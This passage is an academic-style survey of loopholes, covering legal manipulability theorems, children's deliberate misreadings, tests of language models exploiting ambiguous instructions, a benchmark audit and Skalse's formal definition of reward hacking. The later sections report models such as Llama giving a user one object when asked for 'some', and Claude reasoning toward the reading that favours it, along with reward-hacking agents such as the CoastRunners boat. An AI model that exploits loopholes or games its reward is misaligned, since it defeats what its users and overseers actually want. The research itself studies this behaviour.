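The theorem does not settle whether a law ought to follow a ranking, but Katz and Sandroni argue separately that no reasonable law could. They argue that a reasonable law leaves people free to choose between at least some options that affect only themselves, and takes account of how much they have at stake when others would be harmed. An earlier paper, *The Inevitability and Ubiquity of Cycling in All Feasible Legal Regimes* (Katz and Sandroni 2016), gives an example from the law of negligence. Suppose a person may choose freely between an option worth a million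 dollars to him and an option worth one dollar, because neither affects anyone else. Under a ranking, the two must tie. So when the alternative is to spare a stranger some risk, the law must either permit both options or forbid both.

This also answers Levmore's objection. A decision-maker who gives every option a fixed number of points will indeed be consistent, but those points create a ranking, so his law will be unresponsive in the same way.

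No ranking would fit the law of duress even if the excuse depended on how much the threatened loss mattered to the person himself. Suppose our author would rather suffer burns than lose his manuscript. The revised law excuses him if the gangsters threaten the manuscript, but not if they threaten to burn him. Then both options are legal when he chooses between x and z, only y is legal when he chooses between x and y, and both are legal when he chooses between y and z. This is the earlier pattern with y and z exchanged. Katz and Sandroni observe that he now has a reason to endanger his manuscript instead of his body, since the law lets him do more to protect the manuscript.

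How a law can be manipulated may depend on details that reasonable people disagree about. In another of Katz and Sandroni's examples, a man can save only one of three things: himself, a cathedral, or a gadget that nobody else cares about. He may choose freely between himself and either of the others, but if the choice is between the cathedral and the gadget, he must save the cathedral.

If he may save the gadget when all three are in danger, the law is manipulable by expansion, because saving the gadget instead of the cathedral becomes legal once he could also have saved himself. The justification is that he could have let the cathedral go to save himself, and the choice between himself and the gadget is his own. The law could instead forbid saving the gadget in this case, on the grounds that only his own safety could justify losing the cathedral. It is then manipulable by contraction, because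 he may save the gadget once the cathedral is beyond saving.

This argument needs only one case in which a person is free to choose between two options, A and B, but when the alternative is a third option, C, may choose A and may not choose B. It seems hard to imagine a tolerable legal system without such a case.

### Three creditors

A single law can be open to both kinds of manipulation, as with circular priority among creditors. A borrower pledges the same property to three lenders in turn. Lender a fails to register his claim. Lender b knows about a's loan and registers his own claim. Lender c, who doesn't know about a's loan, registers after b.

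Under the usual rules, lender a has priority over b, because b knew of the earlier loan. Lender b has priority over c, because b registered first. But c has priority over a, because a never registered and c didn't know about a. An option is now a lender whom the court could put first, and the legal option is the one who has priority. Suppose a is the legal option when all three appear.

| Lenders in court | Who has priority |
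|---|---|
| a and b | a |
| b and c | b |
| a and c | c |
| a, b and c | a |

Lender a loses to c when only the two of them are in court, but wins if he brings b into the case. This is manipulation by expansion. Conversely, c loses when all three appear but wins if b drops out. Since a is still in the case, this is manipulation by contraction. The court awards lender b nothing either way, but a has a reason to pay him to appear and c has a reason to pay him to stay away.

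The same thing happens whichever lender wins the three-way case, because each loses to one of the others in a two-way case. If the court treated all three as equals in the three-way case, contraction would no longer be possible, because no option on the large menu would be illegal. Expansion would still be possible. Sen used ties of this kind to deal with cycles in group decisions, but a court that has to put one creditor first can't do the same.

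### How sensible doctrines combine

Each rule in the creditors' case is reasonable on its own. One rewards people who register their claims, and the other stops them from using registration to defeat a claim they know about. The problem comes from applying them together. Katz and Sandroni generalize this in their Interaction Theorem.

In this model, a *doctrine* is a partial law. It may not apply to some menus, as patent law does not apply to self-defence, but wherever it applies it follows a ranking, so no doctrine is manipulable by itself. A method of combining doctrines satisfies *doctrinal unanimity* if, whenever all the doctrines that apply to a menu give the same result about what is legal, the combined law gives that result too. By the theorem, if there are at least three options and two doctrines, every method that satisfies doctrinal unanimity can produce an extremely manipulable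 law.

The proof requires only one pair of conflicting doctrines, which rank three options, p, q and r. Doctrine 1 ranks p and q equally at the top and r below them. Doctrine 2 ranks p above r and r above q.

| Menu | Doctrine 1 | Doctrine 2 | Combined law |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q | silent | p | p |
| q, r | silent | r | r |
| p, r | p | silent | p |
| p, q, r | p and q | silent | p and q |

No two doctrines apply to the same menu, so they never conflict, and doctrinal unanimity fully determines the combined law. Adding r to the menu of p and q makes q legal. Removing p from the menu of p, q and r makes r legal, even though q, which was legal before, is still available.

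Levmore retells a hospital case that illustrates this kind of interaction. After a road accident, patient A may lose both legs and patient C a finger, and the only doctor has time to treat just one of them. A and C are married, C is a devoted pianist, and A insists that C go first. Then B, a stranger, arrives and may lose one leg. Medical need puts A before B and B before C, but A's consent puts C before A. Respect for need and respect for consent are both sensible, but together they produce a cycle. Levmore suggests that the law's tendency to use sharp categories helps to hide such cycles. The legal question is whether A can give up his place in the queue, not whether he has given up seven-tenths of it.

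Doctrinal unanimity is hard to object to, but the theorem also assumes that the method of combination must work for every possible set of doctrines. It shows that any given method fails for some set, but not that the doctrines of any actual country form such a set. Katz and Sandroni nevertheless conclude that all reasonable legal systems are extremely manipulable. For existing law, that conclusion depends on examples such as the three creditors, which do show extreme manipulability wherever those priority rules apply.

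### Reaching a forbidden result by permitted steps

Many real schemes take several steps. Huang describes a cartoon about a lawyer for children, whose client Suzy wants to join her friend Amanda near the front of a cinema queue. The rules allow Amanda to let Suzy in ahead of her, but not behind her unless the next child agrees, and the next child objects. The lawyer advises Suzy to persuade Amanda to let her in ahead, and then to let Amanda in ahead of her. Suzy ends up right behind Amanda, and both girls have kept to the rules.

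In Katz and Sandroni's terms, a law is manipulable through *resequencing* if a legal route and a mixed route connect the same two options. A route leads from one option to another through a series of menus. It is a *legal route* if every step leads to an option that is legal on the menu at that step. It is a *mixed route* if every step starts from a legal option but at least one step leads to an illegal one.

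A robber wants a man's property. At first the man can hand it over, resist with moderate force or kill the robber, and only killing is illegal. Going straight from the option of handing over the property to that of killing is therefore a mixed route. But the man may lawfully resist, and if the robber responds so violently that the man must either kill him or suffer serious injury, killing becomes legal.

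The author with the manuscript could do something similar. He borrows from a loan shark to pay off the gangsters and keep his manuscript. When he can't repay, the loan shark threatens to hurt him unless he commits a crime. Katz and Sandroni, who admit the story is contrived, think he would most likely have the defence of duress. He has then committed a crime and kept his manuscript, an exchange the law forbade him to make directly.

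Under the Equivalence Proposition, a law is manipulable through resequencing if and only if it is manipulable by contraction, expansion or both. If a law isn't manipulable in either of those two ways, a ranking generates it. Each step of a legal route then leads to an option that ranks at least as high as the one before. On a mixed route the rank never rises, and it falls at least once, so a legal route and a mixed route can't share both their first and last options. Conversely, any manipulation by contraction or expansion supplies a pair of one-step routes, because the same step is legal on one menu and illegal on the other.

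This suggests an answer to an old puzzle in company law. Many American states do not allow a company to reimburse an officer who has to pay damages for breaching his duty to it, but they often allow it to buy insurance that covers the same damages. Companies have even set up subsidiaries to act as the insurer. Scholars have tried to explain the difference, for example by suggesting that insurers monitor management. Katz and Sandroni suggest that there may be no reason for it. When a law doesn't follow a ranking, there can be several ways to reach much the same result, and some of them will be legal.

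### Loopholes and ordinary planning

A critic could say that these definitions are far too broad. Katz and Sandroni remark on how fluid the boundary is between circumvention and ordinary legal planning. In one of their examples, a taxpayer gives away shares so that the new owner, who pays tax at a lower rate, receives the dividends. In another, a manufacturer whose workers are certain to be negligent from time to time replaces them with the best available machine. The machine causes just as many accidents, but the manufacturer is no longer liable because nobody has been negligent. People would disagree about whether this is a loophole or an ordinary business decision.

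The model can't settle such cases because manipulability is a property of a law, not of a person's actions. A law with a duty to retreat is manipulable even if nobody ever provokes an attack. A hiker cornered by a stranger on a cliff path has the same menu as an avenger who chose the path because it had no exit, so C returns the same result for both. To say that only the avenger exploited a loophole, we have to add that he changed the menu himself to make the killing legal. The gap account needed a similar addition to distinguish the haulier who splits his load to save the fee from the one with a small cart.

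Another objection is that nothing is wrong with a law whose verdicts change with circumstances, since a man who can't escape is in a worse position than one who can. Katz and Sandroni would agree, since they argue that reasonable laws are manipulable because they respond to such differences. Katz, in *Rational Choice versus Lawful Choice*, argues more generally that lawyers routinely break consistency conditions that economists regard as minimal requirements of rationality. Even a fully rational lawmaker might make such a law. Feddersen, Katz and Sandroni (2024), in *The Law-Decision Game*, model one who anticipates how people will respond and whose penalties can deter some acts but not others. They find that the best law he can make may still lead rational people to choose in cycles.

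A law could also consider how the available options arose, for instance by refusing the defence to people who removed their own escape route. But Katz and Sandroni prove in their Anti-Evasion Proposition that only a strict law can block every manoeuvre of this sort, and a strict law would have to treat killing as always legal or always illegal.

Katz concludes that if loopholes are a matter of logic, lawyers have no reason to feel bad about using them. Huang quotes him comparing a lawyer who exploits a loophole to a chess player who makes a strategic sacrifice. Huang seems right to reply that people object less to the existence of loopholes than to what a particular lawyer does with one for a particular client, and that anyone who chooses to exploit a loophole is responsible for that choice, even if loopholes are unavoidable.

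The economist Robin Hanson, in *More Random Hypocrisy*, faults Katz for not considering that people may be built to appear to support norms while evading them. A commenter answered that this explanation is superfluous if loopholes are logically inevitable. That would follow only if the logic explained every loophole. The theorems show that a reasonable legal system will have some loopholes, but they don't explain why legislators close one and leave another open for decades, which hypocrisy might explain.

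### What counts as the same option

The model depends on how we describe the options. In the duress case, x is "helping in the robbery" whatever the gangsters have threatened. A critic could divide it into "helping in order to avoid pain" and "helping in order to save a manuscript". The law then permits the first and forbids the second, and neither changes status when the available options change. Katz and Sandroni reply that redescribing options this way would make any set of choices consistent, even one that really is inconsistent. They also argue that the meaning of an option must not depend on which other options are available.

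That is a fair reply to someone who invents distinctions only to rescue a law from the theorem. But someone still has to decide which differences between acts matter, and that decision can determine whether there is a loophole. The haulier's four acts, as first described, are an example. Paying for one heavy trip, making two light trips and taking a light load are legal on every menu. Making the heavy trip without paying is illegal whenever one of the others is available. A ranking with three acts tied at the top and one below them generates this law, so the law isn't manipulable, even though the two light trips are the loophole that the gap account was designed to find.

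If outcomes are described only by how much of the 150 kg is inside the town without payment, the possible outcomes are "none", "half" and "all". At the start, the haulier may legally choose "none" or "half", but not "all". After the first trip, "none" is no longer possible, and he may legally choose either "half" or "all". Removing an option has made "all" legal, which is manipulation by contraction. The haulier can therefore legally achieve in two trips a result that would be illegal in one.

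The model can therefore represent the haulier's loophole, but only if one heavy trip and two light ones count as ways of reaching the same result. They count as such because the town's purpose is to charge for goods, not loads. Katz relied on purpose in a similar way in his 2011 book. As Huang points out, he did not define a loophole. He said only that he meant what everybody else means, which is apparent glitches that let clients do things that seem to subvert a law's purpose. He therefore used something close to the gap account to pick out the cases, and the voting analogy to explain why they keep occurring.

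With Sandroni he makes a more modest claim than he did in 2010. They say their approach complements the standard account, although they doubt that a law without a ranking has an overall purpose. In the haulier's case the two accounts fit together, because the purpose determines which acts count as the same option, and the model can then be used to identify the manipulation. Someone who thought the town only wanted to protect its road surface would have good reason to treat one heavy trip and two light ones as different options, and would then find no manipulation.

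## The loophole as a deliberate misreading

Psychologists have proposed that a person uses a loophole when they know what somebody meant and deliberately act on another reading that suits them better. This account depends on what the person understood, unlike definitions based on whether a rule's text departs from its purpose or whether a law is manipulable.

*Loopholes: A Window into Value Alignment and the Communication of Meaning* (Bridgers, Qian and colleagues, 2025) begins with the Russian revolution of 1917, when officers ordered Cossack cavalry to block a march of mill-workers. The Cossacks lined up their horses but kept still while the marchers ducked under them. *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021) describes a mother who tells her daughter that she doesn't want to see anything on the floor when she comes back.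 The girl piles all her toys on the bed and can go on playing with them.

### How a listener arrives at a misreading

In 2021, Bridgers and colleagues proposed a model, stated in words, in which a listener works out what a speaker wants, plans what to do, and weighs the speaker's goals against the listener's own. Peng Qian, Bridgers and others followed it with a computational account, *Ambivalence by Design* (2024). The formulas below express a simple version of the 2021 proposal, using invented numbers.

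To work out what the speaker wants, the listener uses the Rational Speech Acts framework, a standard model of cooperative conversation. She imagines a speaker who chooses words with a listener in mind. Suppose a woman with ten rings hears "give me some of your rings". Taken literally, "some" is true of one ring and of several, and she thinks both equally likely beforehand. Let $p_0(m \mid u)$ be the probability that a purely literal listener gives to meaning m after hearing u. For "some" it is 1/2 for each meaning, and for "one" it is 1 for a single ring. A speaker who wants to be understood favours words that would lead a literal listener to the right meaning:

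$$s(u \mid m) = \frac{p_0(m \mid u)}{\sum_{u'} p_0(m \mid u')}$$

If he wants one ring, he says "one" with probability 2/3 and "some" with probability 1/3. If he wants several, "some" is the only one of the two expressions that fits. The woman reasons backwards from this:

$$p_1(m \mid u) = \frac{s(u \mid m)}{\sum_{m'} s(u \mid m')}$$

Having heard "some", she gives several rings a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4, and one ring 1/4.

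A cooperative listener would now hand over several rings. But if planning shows that this would turn out badly for her, it can trigger what Bridgers and colleagues call a "loophole search", in which she reweights the possible readings by how useful they are to her. With v(m) for usefulness, the simplest form is

$$q(m) \propto p_1(m \mid u)\, v(m)$$

If the one-ring reading is six times as useful to her, it gets a weight of 1/4 × 6 = 1.5, against 3/4 for the other, and she acts on it. She still thinks he is three times as likely to want several rings as one, and supposes that he wants one only for the purpose of planning. This distinguishes a deliberate misreading from wishful thinking. A reading that the words rule out, such as taking "some" to mean none, has a probability of zero, so its weight is zero however useful it would be.

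She still has to choose between complying, refusing and misreading. Let b(a) be the benefit of act a to the listener, g(a) its benefit to the speaker, λ how much the listener cares about the speaker's goals, and k(a) the trouble that follows. The value of the act is then

$$V(a) = b(a) + \lambda\, g(a) - k(a)$$

For the girl with the toys, the numbers might be:

| Response | b | g | k | V if λ = 0.2 | V if λ = 0.8 |
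|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the toys away | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Leaves them on the floor | 5 | 0 | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Piles them on the bed | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

The girl piles the toys on the bed if she cares little about what her mother wants, and tidies up if she cares a lot. If nothing she did could get her into trouble, a girl with λ = 0.2 would leave the toys on the floor, for a value of 5. A loophole is therefore attractive only when the two people's goals conflict and open refusal could lead to trouble. Bridgers, Qian and colleagues found that people predict loopholes most often under those two conditions.

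### Whether misreading really costs less

For the 2021 paper, Bridgers and colleagues surveyed 260 American parents about 425 children. The parents reported that 60 percent of the children used loopholes or had done so in the past. On average, the habit began at 5.6 years, peaked at 7.4 and faded at 9.3. For example, one child who was told to do some reading read a sentence, and another who was told to stop jumping on "that couch" moved to the other one.

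Bridgers and colleagues then turned nine such stories into scenarios with three endings each, in which the child complied, refused or found a loophole. They asked 55 adults to rate the consequences on a scale from 0 to 3. Compared with refusal, the adults expected a loophole to bring 0.65 points less trouble, upset the parent 0.68 points less and seem 0.77 points funnier to the parent. In a pilot with 20 children, the younger half (up to about six years old) expected a loophole to bring 0.61 points less trouble than refusal, and the older half expected 1.16 points less.

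The studies asked for predictions about imaginary parents, and the sample of children was small. They support the claim that people expect parents to be more lenient about loopholes than about open disobedience, but how much more lenient parents are in practice remains unknown. Bridgers and colleagues explain the expected leniency partly by plausible deniability. In one example, a boy playing on an Xbox was told to stop and picked up a PlayStation. A nine-year-old thought the boy might honestly have been confused, or might have understood and been "deliberately trying to do it".

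Using a loophole does not always get a child into less trouble than disobeying outright. Bridgers and colleagues suggest that a child who is told to stop hitting his sister and starts kicking her may get into more trouble than one who goes on hitting. Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) likewise report in *Skirting the Sacred* that moral violations make intentional misunderstandings worse. Deniability also weakens as children grow up, because people are less likely to believe that a fifteen-year-old has misunderstood.

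A few parents reported that their children used loopholes at age two. Bridgers and colleagues think these children more likely misunderstood. On this account, an observer can't identify a loophole from behaviour alone, because a toddler who reads one sentence and stops after misunderstanding an instruction behaves exactly like a seven-year-old who misreads it on purpose.

### Testing language models for the four abilities

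Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, draw on the psychologists' work for a list of what an exploiter must be able to do:

- represent their own goal;
- infer the other person's goal;
- recognize that the two conflict;
- recognize that the instruction is ambiguous.

Earlier researchers had asked language models to judge other people's loopholes and to invent new ones. Choi and colleagues instead put 14 models from 2024 and early 2025 in situations where the models could use a loophole themselves.

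In one test, the instructions gave the model a number of objects, such as gold rings or pencils, and told it to keep as many as possible but to give them away when requested. A user then asked for "some". Giving none counted as refusal, giving one as using the loophole, and giving more as compliance. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave one, even when it had 10,000. Most of the other models gave more than one, and usually gave more as their stock increased.

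Choi and colleagues checked separately whether the models could identify what the user wanted. Asked to choose between "one" and "more than one", 11 of the 14 models, including Llama 70B and Gemini, answered "more than one" every time. So ignorance of ordinary English doesn't explain the single ring. But because this separate question left out the instruction to keep as many objects as possible, it shows only that Llama could infer the user's intent, not that it did so while deciding how many rings to give.

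Another test used sentences of the form "A and B or C". In one tax example, a client pays 30 percent if he "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity", and 10 percent otherwise. He lives in New York, is single and has donated. He pays 30 percent if the condition means "(Texas and married) or donated", and 10 percent if it means "Texas and (married or donated)". Choi and colleagues paired every example with a copy that had the two rates swapped. A model that always grouped the words in the same way would choose the lower rate in one version and the higher rate in the other, and so score 50 on a scale from 0 (always the lower rate) to 100 (always the higher). A card game used the same kind of sentence, but the model's goal was to get the higher number.

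| Model | Card game (100 = always the better outcome) | Tax (0 = always the better outcome) | How often the model thought the government would prefer the higher tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.8 | 39.2 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.7 | 43.4 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 55.3 | 43.9 | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 54.0 | 31.2 | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.4 | 42.1 | 7% |

Claude sometimes chose whichever of the two groupings benefited it more. When the facts left only one possible answer, it gave that answer in 93 percent of card games and nearly all tax cases. Llama, which had readily exploited the word "some", showed no reliable effect in the card game, while Claude usually gave away more than one ring. These results show no sign of a general disposition to use loopholes that some models have and others lack.

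The tax scores are hard to interpret, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge, because many models answered that the government would prefer the lower tax. Some cited the Laffer curve, which holds that high rates can reduce revenue. On that view, there is no conflict of goals. In the card game, Choi and colleagues asked whether the opponent would prefer the player to get more points or fewer, and most of the models correctly answered fewer. But an opponent would prefer that whatever the rule meant, so the answer doesn't show whether the model could identify which grouping the rule's author intended, or whether the author intended either.

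The models' written reasoning is more direct evidence. When asked for pencils, Llama wrote that "some" is ambiguous and typically implies a small, non-specific quantity, then settled on one pencil as the smallest quantity that would satisfy the request. In one card game, Claude worked out that its card earned 10 points, then considered whether any valid interpretation would give it 90, found one, and wrote that it would argue for that. Claude's reasoning here looks very much like a search for a loophole. Choi and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's answer, and they take no position on whether models have beliefs about intent.

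The paper describes the models as exploiting loopholes to their own advantage, but the instructions gave them the goal of keeping the rings. Llama had two orders, and giving one ring came closest to satisfying both. A shop assistant told by an employer to "give away as little as you can" might do the same without caring about rings.

### Loopholes with no exploiter

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, September 2026) leaves bad intent out of its definition of a loophole. The paper audits τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent acts as a customer-service worker and must follow a written company policy. The benchmark compares the agent's actions with a single correct course of action, known as the gold. Cao defines a policy loophole as a point where the policy is silent, ambiguous or open to several defensible readings, so that a competent agent could justify more than one course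 of action from the text. Cao separates this from an *annotation conflict*, in which the gold contradicts the policy on every reading.

Suppose R is the set of defensible readings and A(r) is the set of actions allowed under reading r. In a loophole, the readings allow different actions, and the gold answer is in A(r) for at least one r in R. In an annotation conflict, no reading in R allows the gold answer. A loophole can be fixed by clarifying the policy or accepting more than one answer, while an annotation conflict requires correcting the gold answer.

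Cao found 17 loopholes and one annotation conflict in the policies for an airline and a retailer. Fifteen of the loopholes were in the airline's policy. Five loopholes affected scoring, on 7 of the airline's 50 tasks and none of the retailer's 114. The retailer's software closed the gaps in its policy by rejecting further changes to an order once it had been modified.

One airline loophole resembles the legal routes of Katz and Sandroni, where a series of permitted steps leads to a forbidden result. The policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket but lets every passenger change cabin, so a passenger might try to upgrade first and then change flights. The gold solution for one task required this manoeuvre, while the gold solution for another required the agent to refuse everything the passenger asked for, and counted the manoeuvre as a failure. The benchmark's maintainers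 later released a new version that revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao had identified, without changing either policy. The manoeuvre was still right in only one of the two tasks, because the simulated passenger now asked for the upgrade in that task and refused it in the other.

Cao tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task. The models succeeded in 37 percent of runs on the affected tasks and 51 percent on the airline's other tasks. GPT-5 had the largest gap, succeeding in 32 percent of runs on the affected tasks and 65 percent on the others, where it was the strongest of the three. At least six of Kimi's runs on two of the affected tasks ended in repeated tool errors, so not every failure was due to the policy. Deciding whether a reading is defensible also requires judgement, which Cao tries to constrain with explicit criteria.

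Under this definition, an agent can encounter a loophole without exploiting anything. The airline may give a passenger a certificate for a delay "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". In one task, GPT-5 read this as excluding passengers who keep their bookings, and withheld the certificate in all four runs. The gold answer was to issue it. GPT-5 gained nothing from its reading, which was arguably the more careful one.

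Cao also treats purpose differently from the standard account. In another task, the agent must decide whether cancelling a ticket and booking a new one counts as modifying it. Cao calls refusing this the "spirit-of-the-rule" reading and allowing it the "letter-of-the-rule" reading, and counts both as defensible. That is sensible in an audit of test scores, where the agent has only the text to go on. As a general definition, it would make it impossible to say that somebody had defeated a rule's purpose, because the purpose would be only one defensible reading among others.

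### When the words are clear

The psychologists' account fits the "some" and "that couch" examples well, but it poorly fits the haulier who splits his consignment to save the fee. He understands the word "load" exactly as the toll collector does, however a court might later judge his purpose. Many tax schemes work the same way. The debtor in Katz and Sandroni's work needn't misread anything either, because his pension really is exempt from his creditors' claims.

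In the psychologists' own leading example, too, the girl gives no word an unusual meaning, since nobody thinks a bed is part of the floor. She treats her mother's words as a complete statement of what her mother wanted. If that counts as a misreading, the haulier also misreads when he treats the wording of the fee as a complete statement of what the town wanted. The account then covers clear words as well, but the exploiter no longer has to notice an ambiguity, only that text and purpose diverge. This comes close to the gap account with a knowledge requirement added.

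Another difference is that the girl gets a discount because her mother might believe she was confused, or might laugh, while the haulier needs neither response. He can tell the toll collector exactly what he is doing, and if the collector is bound by the text, he owes nothing. He is protected by a limit on the official's power that does not apply to a mother. In the formula above, k for a successful tax scheme can be zero even when everyone knows what the taxpayer is doing.

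The two accounts differ on a haulier who avoids the fee while sincerely believing that the town wants lighter loads. He uses a loophole under the gap account, but under the psychologists' account, which requires knowledge, he has made a mistake that happens to save him money. The psychologists' definition seems the better guide to blame. His beliefs make no difference to a town deciding whether to reword its fee, because it loses the same money.

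### Exploits that nobody understood

The boat in CoastRunners that circled a lagoon for points is a clearer case than the mistaken haulier, since it had no view of the researchers' aim. A definition based on text, purpose and incentive includes the boat because its reward allowed the circling, the circling defeated the aim, and training would not have favoured it if the targets had been worth nothing. The deliberate-misreading account excludes the boat. Nobody made a request to it, and nothing in the published description of the case suggests that it represented the goal of finishing the race, let alone noticed a conflict with it. Bridgers and colleagues make the same point about programs that learned to delete a game to avoid the penalty for losing, writing that such machines do not wilfully misunderstand goals "any more than a bridge is being lazy by falling down".

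That comparison, written in 2021, suits the boat better than it suits Llama, which could state what the user probably wanted and then give one ring. In the psychologists' account, people who exploit a loophole not only have the four abilities but also weigh what they might lose, and here the models behaved differently from people. Llama was no more generous with cheap objects than with expensive ones. Choi and colleagues also gave the models 36 stories by Bridgers, Qian and colleagues, in which a boss, an equal or a subordinate makes an ambiguous request. People's use of loopholes varies with such relationships, but the models' choices showed no consistent pattern.

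A trained system might also be able to describe an intent without that ability affecting what it does. Training might strengthen the habit of giving one ring simply because it scores well, while the system uses its knowledge of what "some" usually means only when asked about it. To test this, a researcher would have to change what the system believes about the user's intent, keep the reward and the wording the same, and see whether its behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the system is closer to the boat than to the girl with the toys, even if it can explain what the user meant.

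## Hackable and unhackable pairs of reward functions

Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking does not depend on what an agent knows or intends. In the boat race, the game's score ranked circling the lagoon above finishing the course, while the researchers' aim ranked finishing higher. That one reversal is enough to make the score and the true reward a hackable pair.

### The definition

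Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the returns under two reward functions, and let Π be a set of policies in some environment. The two reward functions are *hackable* on Π if it contains policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If Π contains no such policies, the pair is *unhackable*.

Both inequalities are strict, so a tie under either reward does not count as an inversion. An unhackable proxy may therefore omit distinctions in the true reward, as long as it never reverses one.

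The definition is also symmetric, since swapping π and π′ swaps the roles of the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues admit that this is counter-intuitive when one reward represents what people want and the other is what training optimizes. They considered counting only sequences of policies along which the proxy return rises, but this restriction doesn't change which pairs are hackable, because the two policies in any inversion already form such a sequence.

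Whether a pair is hackable depends on the environment and on Π. Adding policies to Π can create inversions but cannot remove any, so a guarantee for a small set may not hold for a larger one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition canonical but particularly strict. It proves a guarantee for a set of only two policies, the policy that is optimal under its repaired reward and a reference policy. This rules out an inversion between those two but not between any others.

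Skalse and colleagues consider every pair of policies in Π, not just the policy that is best under the proxy, because training may stop at any policy. It often settles on one that is not optimal, and performance can suddenly improve. In one case they cite, better tuning led a simulated running robot to cartwheel, and it scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator.

They use three further terms:

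- A reward is *trivial* on Π if every policy in Π has the same return under it.
- Two rewards are *equivalent* on Π if they rank its policies in exactly the same way, ties included.
- A reward $R_2$ is a *simplification* of $R_1$ if it ties some policies that $R_1$ ranks apart and otherwise leaves the ranking alone. So $J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi')$ implies $J_2(\pi) \le J_2(\pi')$, and $J_1(\pi) = J_1(\pi')$ implies $J_2(\pi) = J_2(\pi')$.

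A trivial proxy is unhackable with any true reward, but it provides no guidance for training. An equivalent proxy is also unhackable, but it must preserve every distinction in the true reward. A designer would like a proxy between these two, one that omits some distinctions but is still safe to optimize.

Unhackability is not transitive, so a designer can't prove that two rewards are unhackable by linking them through a chain of intermediate rewards. For example, a trivial reward, which values all policies equally, is unhackable with any given reward and also with that reward's negation, even though those two rank policies in opposite order wherever they don't tie.

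### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a fixed choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight policies. A reward function gives each room a number of points, and the return is the total for the rooms cleaned. Under the reward [1, 2, 3], for example, cleaning the attic and the kitchen gives a return of 4.

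Suppose the true reward is [1, 1, 1], and a designer tries two proxies that leave rooms out.

| Rooms cleaned | True reward [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

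The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable because it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Cleaning only the attic has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2.

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable. If one policy scores higher than another on this proxy, it earns at least one more point from the attic and bedroom. The other policy can make up at most one point by cleaning the kitchen, so it can match the first policy's true reward but not exceed it.

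A designer might instead keep all the rooms and ignore small differences in their value. If the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (true return 2.5) above the kitchen alone (true return 3). Skalse and colleagues suggest a rough guide: leaving things out is safe if together they matter no more than any one of the things kept. They found no simple general rule for this environment, so a designer has to check that the proxy and the true reward never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders.

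The proxy [1, 1, 0] is not a simplification of the true reward [1, 1, 1], even though it drops a room, because the true reward gives the same return for cleaning only the attic as for cleaning only the kitchen, while the proxy gives different returns. By contrast, [1, 1, 1] is a simplification of [1, 1.5, 2], which gives all eight policies different returns.

### What randomizing does

The safe proxy [1, 1, 0] stops being safe if the robot can toss a coin. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic as well. The first scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. The second scores an average of 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward, so the two reward functions rank the policies in opposite orders.

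Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this to any finite environment. If a policy set contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the policy set are equivalent on it. Roughly, a set of policies is open if any small enough change to the probabilities of a policy in the set gives another policy in the set.

The set of all randomized policies contains an open set, and so do many smaller sets. The policies whose proxy return is within a fixed margin of the best contain one, however small the margin, so an open set remains even after excluding low-scoring policies, where training is unlikely to end. Nearly deterministic policies, which in each state take some action with a probability of at least, say, 0.99, also contain an open set. Skalse's later summary for the Alignment Forum, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, adds the policies sufficiently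 close to a given starting policy.

The abstract of *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022, NeurIPS version) states the theorem less exactly. It says that when all randomized policies are allowed, two rewards "can only be unhackable if one of them is constant". This omits equivalent rewards, such as a reward and its double, which rank all policies identically even if neither is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) omits the constant case and reports that an unhackable proxy must be the true reward up to scaling. It treats unhackability as too restrictive and defines hacking relative to a baseline policy instead.

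Equivalent rewards can differ by more than scaling. A designer can add a bonus for entering a state and subtract a matching amount, adjusted for discounting, for leaving it. This shifts the return of every policy by the same constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same even though the two reward functions may look quite different. The theorem therefore allows useful and safe proxies, but only ones that distinguish between all the policies that the true reward distinguishes between.

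### A picture in two dimensions

The theorem holds because return is linear in *visit counts*. The visit count of a state and action is the expected number of times a policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted:

$$F^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{1}(s_t = s, a_t = a)\right]$$

The return multiplies each visit count by the reward for that state and action and adds the results:

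$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

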